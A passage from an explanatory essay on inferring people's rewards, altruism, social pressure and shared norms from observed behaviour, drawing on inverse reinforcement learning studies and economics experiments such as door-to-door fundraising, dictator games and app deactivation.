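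The equations for the hunters hold at every equilibrium, so an analyst who knows how often each person takes each action can still use them. But if the analyst tests a reward function by computing its equilibrium and comparing that with the data, the computed equilibrium may not be the one the group is in, and then the true reward function looks wrong. Forecasts have the same problem, because after a change the group may end up in any of several equilibria.

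Further assumptions can remove much of the ambiguity. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is only one reward function to infer. Freihaut and Ramponi show that if each player's action also contributes separately to the reward, behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a condition under which behaviour in competitive games uniquely determines the reward function. When the condition fails, it keeps every reward function that fits the behaviour. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also infers how reliably the players choose. It does this by fixing the overall size of the rewards, because larger rewards and more reliable choices have the same effect on behaviour. These results suit competitive games such as chess better than situations such as a dinner, where the host and the guest can both benefit.

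Besides rewards, the analyst needs to know what people expect of each other. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) inferred reward functions for pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The method assumes that each mouse has accurate expectations about the other, and it takes those expectations from the recorded behaviour. In five pairs, the leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own location, and the followers' depended mainly on their distance from the leader.

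Zhang and colleagues look for rewards compatible with the behaviour and do not claim to have found the true ones. This seems right, because a follower may value the leader's company, but it may equally well want only the reward and expect the leader to reach the right zone.

### Separating kindness from taste

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, concentrate on one social cause, concern for others, and ask when an analyst can separate it from what people want for themselves. In a group of n people, they assume that person i acts on the reward

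Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other people's intrinsic rewards).

Here rᵢ is the person's intrinsic reward and λᵢ is their level of altruism. Someone with λ = 0 is indifferent to others, someone with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as their own, and someone with λ = −1 wants to harm others as much as to benefit themselves. If everyone has λ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and if everyone has λ = n − 1 they share the same goal.

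We can see the difficulty, and the way out, with two slices of cake and a companion who gets whichever slice the guest leaves. Let x be how much the guest prefers the large slice. If the companion prefers it by 2, taking it is worth x − 2λ to the guest. With β = 2, these four guests behave identically:

| Guest's own preference for the large slice (x) | Altruism (λ) | Takes the large slice if the companion wants it | Takes the large slice if the companion is indifferent |
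|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 88% |
| −1 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| −2 | −0.5 | 12% | 2% |

The guest in the last row likes small slices and is slightly spiteful. Spite gives them a reason to take the large slice, which their companion wants, but their preference for small slices is stronger. When the companion doesn't care about cake, the four guests behave differently.

In the table, the analyst knows what the companions want. Villin and Dimitrakakis do not assume this, so the analyst must also learn about the companions by observing each of them in more than one group. Their theorem applies to groups of n people drawn from a pool of n + 1. Suppose the analyst observes each person in two groups, and the companions in one behave differently enough from those in the other to change what that person's actions lead to. Then behaviour determines everyone's altruism exactly,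 and everyone's intrinsic rewards up to a constant. For three people who work in pairs, observing all three possible pairs can be enough.

The theorem extends the idea of Cao and colleagues that an analyst can remove ambiguity by watching the same person in two environments. Here the environments are two groups of companions. An analyst who overestimates the person's altruism has to adjust the estimate of that person's tastes to keep predicting the same behaviour. But the adjustment depends on what the companions want and do, so each group requires a different one, and the person has only one set of tastes. Adjusting the companions' tastes instead would make the predictions of their own behaviour wrong.

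The analyst's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that concern for others is the only social cause of a guest's choices, as the polite guest shows. This guest prefers the large slice by 1 but loses 2 by seeming greedy, whoever is at the table. They take the large slice 12% of the time with either companion, the same as the guest in the third row. An analyst using the altruism model would wrongly conclude, with growing confidence, that the guest is selfish and likes small slices. Changing the companion separates altruism from taste because the effect of altruism depends on the companion, but the analyst has to change who is watching to separate politeness from taste.

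### Three chefs in a kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this on simulated people who followed their formula. Their main method first estimates how each person behaves in each group, then favours reward functions under which everyone's behaviour is close to a Boltzmann response to the others' behaviour. This avoids computing equilibria, which takes a lot of computing power and could produce the wrong equilibrium.

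Four people took turns playing in groups of three in randomly generated games. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024. The error rose to 0.352 when the same total amount of data came from a single group. A second method, which does compute equilibria, had errors of 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. So a single group can sometimes give good estimates in practice, at least when people are in equilibrium and the analyst starts with sensible assumptions about which rewards are likely. The second method was less reliable in games with four players.

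A further experiment used a kitchen modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. There were three chefs, and two worked on each shift. One valued delivering dishes, one valued cooking them, and one valued both. All three were indifferent or slightly hostile to their colleagues, with λ between −0.25 and 0, and could get in each other's way by blocking the cooking pot. After learning from 1,000 recorded shifts, an AI system replaced one chef. It used the inferred rewards, but with any level of altruism the experimenters chose. They compared how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards:

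| How the AI system learned | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method, three pairs of chefs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Main method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, a rival method, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the chefs' behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which differ only in whether the data came from several pairs. MAMQL could not use data from more than one pair.

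When the experimenters told the AI system that used MAMQL to be more altruistic, the remaining chef did no better and sometimes did worse. An altruistic assistant serves its partner's *inferred* rewards, so making it more altruistic gives more weight to any errors in them. If a chef often stands in front of the pot to annoy a colleague, for example, an analyst who has seen only this pair may conclude that the chef likes standing there. A very altruistic assistant will then keep the spot free, perhaps leaving the cooking undone. The table supports this explanation, since with one pair the estimates of altruism were still fairly good and the larger errors were in the intrinsic rewards.

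These are good results for the theory, but the simulated chefs were much simpler than real ones. Each chef knew exactly what the others wanted. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who know each other well, but acknowledge that without this knowledge, people's behaviour would change as they learned about their colleagues. Each chef was also equally altruistic towards all the others. If a real chef gives way to the head chef but bullies the trainee, an analyst who assumes equal altruism will explain the difference by attributing tastes to the chef that the chef doesn't have. The method also requires knowledge of how actions affect the kitchen, and the simulated kitchen had only 3,420 possible states.

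### What sharing a burrito reveals

People treat friends, colleagues and strangers differently, and observers use this when they interpret behaviour. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who take bites from the same dishes at a Mexican food truck. A standard model infers that they both wanted several dishes. Most people would also infer that Alice and Bob are a couple or close friends.

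Chen and colleagues model this by adding a cost to the usual reward and effort. The cost is the discomfort of making oneself vulnerable to another person, for instance by biting into the same burrito, and it shrinks as the relationship becomes more intimate:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ,

where intimacy runs from 0 to 1 and γ controls how quickly the discomfort falls.

Suppose a burrito is worth 3 to a hungry pair and 1 to a pair who are not very hungry. They can share it or walk away, and sharing costs them 3 × (1 − intimacy). Colleagues have an intimacy of 0.1 and a couple 0.9. With β = 1, the same action is evidence of very different strength:

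| | If they share | If they walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 3.7 to 1 that they are hungry | 2 to 1 that they are not |
| Couple | 1.4 to 1 that they are hungry | 5.3 to 1 that they are not |

Colleagues who share a burrito despite the awkwardness must want it quite badly, whereas a couple who won't even share one probably don't want it.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern in people's judgements. In six experiments, 1,554 people in the United States read short stories and gave their opinions before and after learning what two characters had done. The two might walk away, fetch a knife to divide the food, or bite from the same piece. Participants inferred how much the two wanted the food when they knew the relationship, and inferred the relationship when they knew how much the two wanted the food. Biting from the same burrito suggested intimacy, but less so if the two were very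 hungry or the nearest knife was far away.

The model's predictions for the food stories correlated at about 0.99 with the average judgements. A model without discomfort gave almost the same estimate of desire whatever the relationship was, and could not infer the relationship at all. The full model also worked for stories about sharing a bed, lending an unlocked phone and confiding in someone about a breakup. The correlation for these stories was still 0.98 with the weights on desire, effort and discomfort that Chen and colleagues had estimated from the food stories.

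Chen and colleagues used a language model to work out what else each pair could have done. It typically suggested two to four alternatives for each story and rated how risky and difficult they were. This is a practical answer to the choice-set problem that Freedman and colleagues studied, but it relies on whatever the model has learned about American manners. In places where people often eat from a shared dish or greet new acquaintances with a kiss, the same actions would be much weaker evidence of intimacy.

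The experiments show how observers interpret behaviour, but they can't show whether the observers are right, because Alice and Bob are fictional and there is no fact about how hungry they were. An AI system that reproduced these judgements perfectly would understand a scene about as well as an American reading a few sentences about it. That would still be a large improvement on a system that recognises only the two people and the burrito.

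The model also covers only one aspect of relationships, and it treats each pair as a single planner with one set of wants. Chen and colleagues note that this leaves out cases where the two people see the relationship differently or one takes part reluctantly. If a junior employee shares a burrito because they are afraid to refuse their manager, the model will infer that the two are close friends.

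## What have experiments shown about the motives behind social behaviour?

Seeing which slice a dinner guest takes in private would help show whether they like small slices or are only being polite. Researchers have run comparable tests, often by letting people decide whether to enter a social situation. If someone gives whenever a collector asks but goes to some trouble to avoid being asked, they probably don't give for the pleasure of it.

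### Answering the door to a fundraiser

Suppose an assistant sees from its records that a household gives $5 whenever someone collects for a children's hospital. The obvious inference is that the household likes supporting the hospital, so the assistant makes sure somebody is home on collection days.

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, studied why people give to charity in an experiment on 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Fundraisers went door to door collecting for either a popular local children's hospital or a little-known hurricane research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. People who enjoy giving should try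 to be at home for the visit, while people who give only because they find it hard to refuse should avoid it.

Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered this by about 4 percentage points and the flyer with the box by nearly 10. Without a flyer, 7% of households gave to the hospital and 5% to the research centre. The plain flyer hardly changed these shares, but the flyer with the box cut them by about 2 points. Almost all of the drop was in gifts of $10 or less, which became about half as common.

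The evidence on giving is weaker than the evidence on opening the door. The fall in giving is statistically significant when the two charities are combined, but not for the hospital alone. In the raw figures, more households gave to the hospital with the box than without it, and this reverses only after adjusting for differences between solicitors, days and places.

To find out how much of the giving came from pressure, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated a behavioural model in which a household that opens the door and gives g dollars gets

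−g + a · log(Γ + g) − S · (10 − g).

The first term is the money it gives up. The second is the satisfaction of giving, where a is the household's altruism and Γ controls how fast the satisfaction levels off. The last is social pressure, which costs the household S for every dollar by which its gift falls short of $10, and disappears for larger gifts. Households that do not open the door feel no pressure. For the hospital, the estimates were about 10.6 for Γ and $0.375 for S, so giving nothing costs a household $3.75 in discomfort. With these numbers we can work out what a surprise visit does to three households:

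| Altruism (a) | Gift if there were no pressure | Gift at the door | Gain or loss from the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0 | $0 | −$3.75 |
| 12 | $1.39 | $8.59 | −$2.00 |
| 20 | $9.39 | $10.00 | +$3.28 |

The household in the middle row cares about the hospital. It would have been slightly better off giving $1.39 freely, but it gives six times as much and wishes the solicitor had not come.

Gifts above $10 are evidence of altruism, because pressure no longer affects them, and avoiding the solicitor is evidence of pressure. To measure that avoidance in dollars, the researchers also asked households to complete surveys for $0, $5 or $10. Each extra dollar at stake changed the probability of answering the door by about 4 percentage points. A household that would refuse the hospital has $3.75 at stake, so its probability of answering should fall by 15 points if it has noticed the flyer. The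 model estimates that only 34% of households noticed and remembered the flyer, so the expected fall across all such households is about 5 points, close to the observed fall.

By these estimates, about three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only 52% were glad of the visit. Averaged over all households contacted, a visit left people $1.10 worse off if it was for the hospital and $0.44 worse off if it was for the research centre, though the second figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. Visits for the hospital, the more popular charity, did more harm because people found it harder to refuse. Offering the opt-out box roughly halved the loss for the hospital visits and slightly raised the hospital's takings after wages, because solicitors could skip households that had ticked it.

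Anyone who liked the charity but disliked talking to solicitors could have given by post or online, but only one household in the experiment did so. The results may not apply to charity in general, though. In a survey, residents reported giving much less at the door than by post or through friends and employers, and a household that avoids solicitors may give gladly in these other ways.

### Paying a dollar to avoid being asked

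Economists often study generosity with the *dictator game*, in which one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Dictators typically give away 20% to 30% of the money, although the stranger can neither reward nor punish them. A natural interpretation is that they care how much the stranger gets.

In *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006), 40 students each decided how to divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. Before the strangers heard anything about the game, the researchers then offered each student $9 to drop out. If the student accepted, the stranger would get nothing and would never learn that there had been money to share. Eleven students accepted, including nine who had just decided to give some money away. Their exits reduced the total that strangers received from $96 to about $66.

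This choice makes no sense for someone who cares only about how much each person gets. A selfish dictator could have kept all $10, and one who cared about the stranger could have kept $9 and given $1. In the altruism model of Villin and Dimitrakakis, keeping the full $10 is better than dropping out at any level of altruism, so an analyst using the model would have to treat these eleven people's choices as mistakes.

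Dana and colleagues propose that dictators dislike giving less than they think the stranger expects. Suppose a dictator thinks the stranger expects $5, and feels each missing dollar as a loss of $1.20. Giving $5 is then worth $5 to the dictator and keeping all $10 is worth $10 − $6 = $4, so this dictator shares equally. Another dictator, who feels a loss of only $0.60 per missing dollar, keeps everything, which is worth $10 − $3 = $7. Both would do better by taking $9 to leave the game without the stranger ever hearing about it. This fits the finding that people who had planned to give a lot were hardly more likely to drop out than people who had planned to give little.

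A second experiment supports the explanation. In a private version of the game, strangers received any gift as part of their payment for another task and never learned where it came from. Only one dictator dropped out, because strangers who did not know about the game could not be disappointed. To model this behaviour, an analyst has to describe the situation in terms of what other people believe as well as what they receive.

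People can also avoid a request by ending a conversation early. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment by Gaertner, in which a Black man telephoned white people, said he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask. A record of only the completed requests would make the liberals look more helpful than they were.

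Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, let people choose whether to enter a setting where they could share. Sharing fell when people could stay out, which shows that some had shared reluctantly. When the researchers paid people to enter, the total amount shared rose, but those who entered shared less on average because the payment attracted the people who shared least. An analyst who observes only those who enter would therefore draw different conclusions about people's generosity depending on the size of the payment.

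An assistant that saw one of the reluctant sharers give away half of their $10 would probably look for more opportunities for that person to share, even though they might have paid to avoid every one.

### Apps that people use and would pay to abolish

If a student wants $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks, economists would usually say that TikTok is worth $55 to that student. An assistant that accepted this figure would keep the app easy to access and might encourage the student's friends to join.

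Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students what payment they would need to deactivate an app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked what payment the students would need if all the other participants at their university had been asked to deactivate it too. Finally, the students chose between keeping things as they were and having every participant at their university deactivate the app, including themselves. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told the students that some of these choices could be carried out with real money. The table gives the results for students who used each app:

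| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if the others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would *pay* for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would rather everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

The average user would pay $24 for a campus without TikTok. With the value of that campus set at zero, using TikTok while the others use it is worth −$24. Quitting alone is $55 worse, at −$79, so the user keeps the app. For Instagram, the figures are −$6 for using it and −$53 for quitting alone. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a *product market trap*.

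An observer who sees students using the app learns only that −24 is better than −79. The gap of 55 would be the same if the two values were 55 and 0, and the students would then be glad that TikTok exists. The hunters in the previous section posed the same problem, since an observer could not tell from their choices how each felt about what the other did. Students who did not use TikTok provide a rough check on the calculation. They would pay $65 on average for the others to quit, so being without the app while others have it does leave them worse off.

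An assistant that deleted a student's TikTok account because the student wished for a campus without TikTok would make the student $55 worse off. It could do more good by helping a group of friends quit together.

Part of the effect might come from a general dislike of technology companies. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with navigation apps, where non-users face less pressure. Students still valued these apps when asked about everyone giving them up, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. But the valuation was lower than when students were asked about giving them up individually, so this dislike may explain some of the fall for Instagram and TikTok.

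The large-scale deactivation never took place, because it required two thirds of a university's students to sign up. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of reaching that number at 45% on average, so they seem to have taken the question seriously. The sample is a greater concern, because about half of the users declined to take part. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who declined would have preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Users also disagreed widely. The median Instagram user would have needed to be paid $10 to accept a shutdown, so a minority with strong feelings produced the negative average.

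Even for TikTok, wanting everyone to take a four-week break may not mean wishing the app had never existed. Of its users, 60% preferred the break, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. When asked why they still used it, 40% of this smaller group mentioned a fear of missing out and 33% mentioned addiction. For Instagram, the fear of missing out was much more common, at 76%. Someone who is addicted might benefit from quitting alone, so an assistant would need to know which of the two reasons applies.

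In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that college students do not represent all users. They still expect similar pressures in other groups, though probably of a different size.

### Men who misjudge their neighbours

In early 2018, only 4% of young married men in a national Saudi survey had a wife who worked outside the home. Since husbands commonly have the final say in this decision, an analyst might conclude that the men disapprove of such work. A recruitment assistant trained on data from these households would then offer the wives only jobs they could do at home.

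In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked 500 married men in Riyadh anonymously whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% did. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. The researchers offered them money for correctly guessing how many in their group had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low. In a national sample of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the level of support.

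The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, the researchers gave some of the national sample a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Only some lists included the statement about women's work, so the difference in average counts gives the share who agree with it, without anyone revealing their own view. That share was 80%, nearly the same as when the men answered directly.

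The researchers then told a random half of the men in Riyadh how many in their group had agreed. Every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The share choosing the service was 23% among men who had not been told and 32% among those who had. The increase came entirely from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Three to five months later, men who had received the information were also more likely to report that their wives had looked for work:

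| Wife's activity since the experiment | Husband not told | Husband told |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |

The study was too small to show whether more of the wives had found jobs.

These men apparently acted on a false belief about their neighbours, just as Steinhardt and Evans's walker went to a closed café because of a false belief about its opening hours. Most of the men already supported women working, so the information probably changed what they expected others to think, though it may also have persuaded a few opponents.

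Husbands' choices don't reveal what their wives want, so the researchers ran another experiment with about 300 women who had expressed interest in doing telephone surveys from home. A company offered them 20% more pay to do the interviews in shopping malls instead. Among women who heard about the 82% support, 33% chose the malls, compared with 18% of the others. Even so, two thirds of the informed women preferred to work from home, so an assistant that assumed a misunderstanding was holding all of them back would be wrong about many of them.

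*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* surveyed male and female students at King Saud University and largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's employment. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's work affects her family. A man can also sincerely agree that women should be *allowed* to work and still prefer, for his own reasons, that his wife stay at home. This may be why most of the informed husbands chose the gift card.

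### Is social pressure part of what people want?

A critic could say that these people were doing what they wanted, because they gave money to avoid disappointing a stranger or seeming mean. DellaVigna et al. and Dana et al. accept something close to this, since both include social discomfort in their accounts of what people value. An assistant that refused the solicitor on behalf of the household that gives $8.59 would have made things worse if the household still had to stand at the door and feel embarrassed.

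I think the critic is right about what people want once someone has asked them. But a record of gifts only compares giving with refusing, and doesn't show how people feel about being asked. Cao and colleagues showed that a single person's behaviour leaves one number undetermined in each state, and here that number is how much the person likes or dislikes being asked. A flyer or a $9 exit helps to determine it by letting people choose between situations. The mistake therefore matters most when an assistant can influence which situations a person gets into, for example by accepting invitations for them.

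A person's wish to be asked may also change over time. DellaVigna and colleagues note that someone might enjoy giving in the warmth of a personal conversation but dislike the idea when reading a flyer the day before. Their estimates would then reflect the person's preferences when reading the flyer. Another person might be glad afterwards that a solicitor had pushed them into supporting a good cause. Data on who opens the door cannot settle which of a person's views should count, which is the same problem that Carroll and colleagues found with changing preferences.

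The evidence also does not show that generosity is mostly a pretence. Of the 40 dictators, 29 turned down the chance to leave, and most of those 29 gave something. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, tested a version in which the recipients learned nothing about the source of the money and did not know they were in an experiment. Some dictators still gave, and they could not have been responding to the recipients' expectations. Experiments also seem unlikely to attract unusually kind students, since students who donate more in ordinary life are no more likely to take part.

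The laboratory and door-to-door experiments both found that some people give gladly while others would pay to avoid the situation. But the experiments involved different people, so they do not show that someone who takes the $9 would also tick the box on a flyer. An assistant has to find out which kind of giver it is serving. If it ticked the box for every household, the first two households in the table would avoid their losses, but the third would lose the $3.28 it gained from the visit.

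## Can a machine learn a group's values and norms by watching it?

A machine assistant new to a household knows very little about the people in it. It could start from what people in their community usually do, much as a child learns manners by watching adults. To do this, it must infer the group's values (what its members tend to care about) and its norms (the rules they expect one another to follow). Watching many people can provide evidence that watching one person cannot, but it also combines the behaviour of people who act for different reasons.

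### Sharing onions

The strongest recent success is *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a chef earns 10 points by putting three onions in a pot and delivering the soup. The participant's onions were close to the stove, but a second chef in the kitchen next door had to walk much further. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, which took time away from making their own soups. Participants did not know that the second chef was a bot, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

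In the first 60-second round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues used the maximum entropy approach to train IRL agents on this round. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended at the bridge. One agent learned from the Latino participants and another from the White participants. For comparison, the researchers trained a third agent only on sharing and a fourth only on cooking.

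The reward functions used 18 numbers to describe each moment of the game. Most gave the chef's position and direction. The others recorded whether the chef had an onion, whether the other chef had one, and whether there were onions on the bridge or in the pot. Both agents learned to value onions in the pot highly. The agent trained on Latino participants put a higher value on an onion on the bridge and on the other chef holding one.

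To compare the agents, the researchers divided each agent's average reward for a sharing sequence by its average reward for a cooking sequence. This ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino participants, and both agents' ratios fell between those of the agent that always shared and the agent that never did. Without further training, the order stayed the same in six new kitchen layouts, including some where sharing took more steps than cooking. A program that had only memorised the participants' routes could not have adapted to these layouts.

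### From onions to money

The researchers also tested the agents on a decision that had nothing to do with kitchens. An agent started with 5 units of money and its neighbour with 2. Both had regular expenses, and at each of 100 steps the agent could keep its money or give away 1 unit. The researchers replaced "onions in the pot" with "I have money" and "the other chef has an onion" with "the other agent has money", and they carried over the learned values:

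| Training data | Value of having money | Value of the other agent having money |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking only | 1 | 0 |
| White participants | 1 | 0.08 |
| Latino participants | 1 | 0.27 |
| Sharing only | 1 | 1 |

The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often than the one trained on White participants, even when the researchers doubled the number of steps or changed the expenses.

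The test shows an advantage of learning a reward function over copying someone's movements. But the researchers matched the features by hand, and after that the two agents differed only in how much value they put on their neighbour having money. The agent that puts a higher value on this will naturally give more away. No human participant faced the donation decision, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have donated more than the White ones.

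The two decisions also require different sacrifices. The onion decision meant losing a few seconds in a game, whereas the donor earns about 1.25 units a step on average and spends 1.2, so it has almost nothing to spare. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing people on the donation decision. They cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

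### A taste, a norm or a reaction to the game

Participants may have shared onions because they like helping, or because they follow a norm that people should help when asked. They may also have been reacting to this particular game, where requests for help appeared as a symbol on the screen and soups earned points but no money.

In the second round of the experiment, the participants moved to the harder kitchen, where half of them received onions from a helpful bot. Back in the easier kitchen for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as much as they had in the first. The others hardly changed. One minute of receiving help therefore made more difference than group membership, since the Latino participants had shared 1.7 times as much as the White participants. A fixed taste for helping would not change so quickly. Those who had been helped may have been returning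 a favour, or they may have learned from the bot how players were supposed to use the bridge.

Further experiments could help to separate the explanations:

| Change to the experiment | If participants like helping | If they follow a norm | If they are reacting to the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn that most players keep their onions | They share as before | They share less | They share as before |
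| Each soup earns real money | They share somewhat less | They share somewhat less | They may stop sharing |
| They face the donation decision themselves | The groups differ again | The groups differ if the norm covers money | The groups no longer differ |

Researchers could also let participants give up a few points to play in a kitchen without a bridge. This would identify reluctant sharers, as the $9 exit did in the dictator game.

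Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, told the University of Washington that the approach should scale with larger and more varied datasets from each culture. More varied data would help if it included conditions like these, but more recordings of the same game would not.

Men also shared more than women, and Oliveira and colleagues report that this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants but only 22% of the White ones. By a rough calculation, this imbalance could account for between a third and a half of the gap between the groups' averages. The Latino participants still shared significantly more after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics. But the agents learned from the unadjusted recordings, so the "Latino" agent may have partly learned how men play.

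People within each group also differed more than the groups did. For example, the published figures would fit a case in which 42% of the Latino group gave away 0.57 onions per soup, 31% of the White group gave away 0.46, and everyone else gave none. In that case, an agent trained on either group's average would behave like no one in the group, and an assistant that expected every Latino user to share would be wrong about most of them.

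### Weighing several values

Most decisions involve more than one value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means from how much each person cares about it. In its example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city or a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, and so takes the slower motorway despite caring more about efficiency.

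The method first learns what each value means. Experts compare pairs of journeys on one value at a time and rate how much better one is than the other. A neural network learns a reward function for that value from their ratings. IRL then uses each driver's choice of routes to estimate the weight they give each value.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents. Some were firefighters who weighed professional caution against saving lives at almost any risk. Others were drivers on a map of part of Shanghai who weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The inferred reward functions correctly predicted an agent's preference between two randomly chosen courses of action in over 99% of cases for the firefighters and at least 95% for the drivers.

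The inferred weights were less reliable. One simulated driver's weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so both sets of weights led to the same routes. A navigation app could use either, but a city council that wanted to know whether drivers cared about sustainability would get the wrong answer.

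The method also assumes that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that this may not hold in multicultural societies, where an analyst might most want to compare groups. Fairness, for instance, can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. If two groups mean different things by fairness, we learn little by comparing how much weight they give it.

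### Why a norm is not a preference

This method represents norms only through their consequences. The police may catch a driver who breaks a rule, and the driver weighs this risk along with everything else. But many people would not break certain rules even if they were sure of getting away with it.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that IRL alone cannot teach a machine to behave ethically, partly because norms are not preferences. Suppose nobody at one family's table starts eating before the host, insults the host, or asks for a third helping. A reward function fitted to these dinners will give all three actions a low value. Yet the family may forbid the first two but happily serve a third helping to anyone hungry enough to want one. The reward function does not distinguish what people must not do from what they may do but don't. It also doesn't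 represent how the family would treat a guest who started early, or what would count as an excuse.

The same norm can also produce different behaviour. Arnold and colleagues give the example of two people helping someone in pain, one by calling a nurse and the other by holding the person's hand. A machine that only records actions may infer a disagreement where both people are following the same norm.

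They also prove that an ordinary reward function cannot express some norms. For example, two flatmates might take turns having the larger slice of cake. The table looks the same every evening, so the state is the same, but the right action depends on who had the larger slice last time. For any reward function defined on these states and actions, one of the best policies is to give the larger slice to the same person every evening. That policy breaks the rule half the time, and so, on average, does choosing at random. If the reward were the same whoever got the larger slice, taking turns would be optimal, but so would every other policy.

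Adding the previous evening to the state solves this case. But other norms may depend on events much further back. If the state included a person's whole history, no state would ever occur twice and the machine could not generalise. Somebody therefore has to decide which parts of the past matter, just as somebody had to decide which features of the menu mattered to Sen's guest.

Arnold and colleagues propose storing norms separately as logical statements. The machine would then maximise its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. People could correct such a machine by telling it the rule, and it could cite the rule when explaining what it did. The machine might infer the statements from behaviour, so people need not write down every norm in advance.

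### Inferring a rule that everyone shares

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a program that learns a group's norms by watching its members. The program assumes that people have their own desires but mostly follow the same norms. If many people act against their own interests in the same way, a shared norm becomes the more likely explanation.

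Suppose one guest in ten prefers small slices of cake, and guests take the slice they prefer 88% of the time. If there is a norm against taking the large slice, everyone takes the small one 95% of the time. Before watching, the program gives the norm a probability of 0.05. If it sees one guest take the small slice at five dinners, the probability rises only to 0.43, because this guest may just like small slices. If it sees five different guests each take the small slice once, the probability rises to 0.99, because five guests are unlikely to all share that taste.

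The calculation assumes that tastes vary independently from one guest to the next. If everyone in the group had grown up eating small desserts, the program would mistake a shared taste for a norm.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their program in a simulated orchard, where agents ate apples that grew more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted, and another forbade taking apples from someone else's territory. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. On average it found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or about four out of thirteen.

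Some of the extra norms overlapped with real ones, but others were mistakes. For instance, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so nobody had the chance to move in those conditions. The newcomer also gave a low probability, 0.4, to a real norm that required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed.

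Norms inferred by mistake can also become real. When three learners started without any norms and watched one another, they came to share rules, many of which served no purpose. A machine that infers rules a household doesn't have might likewise help establish some that nobody wanted.

### Learning from disapproval

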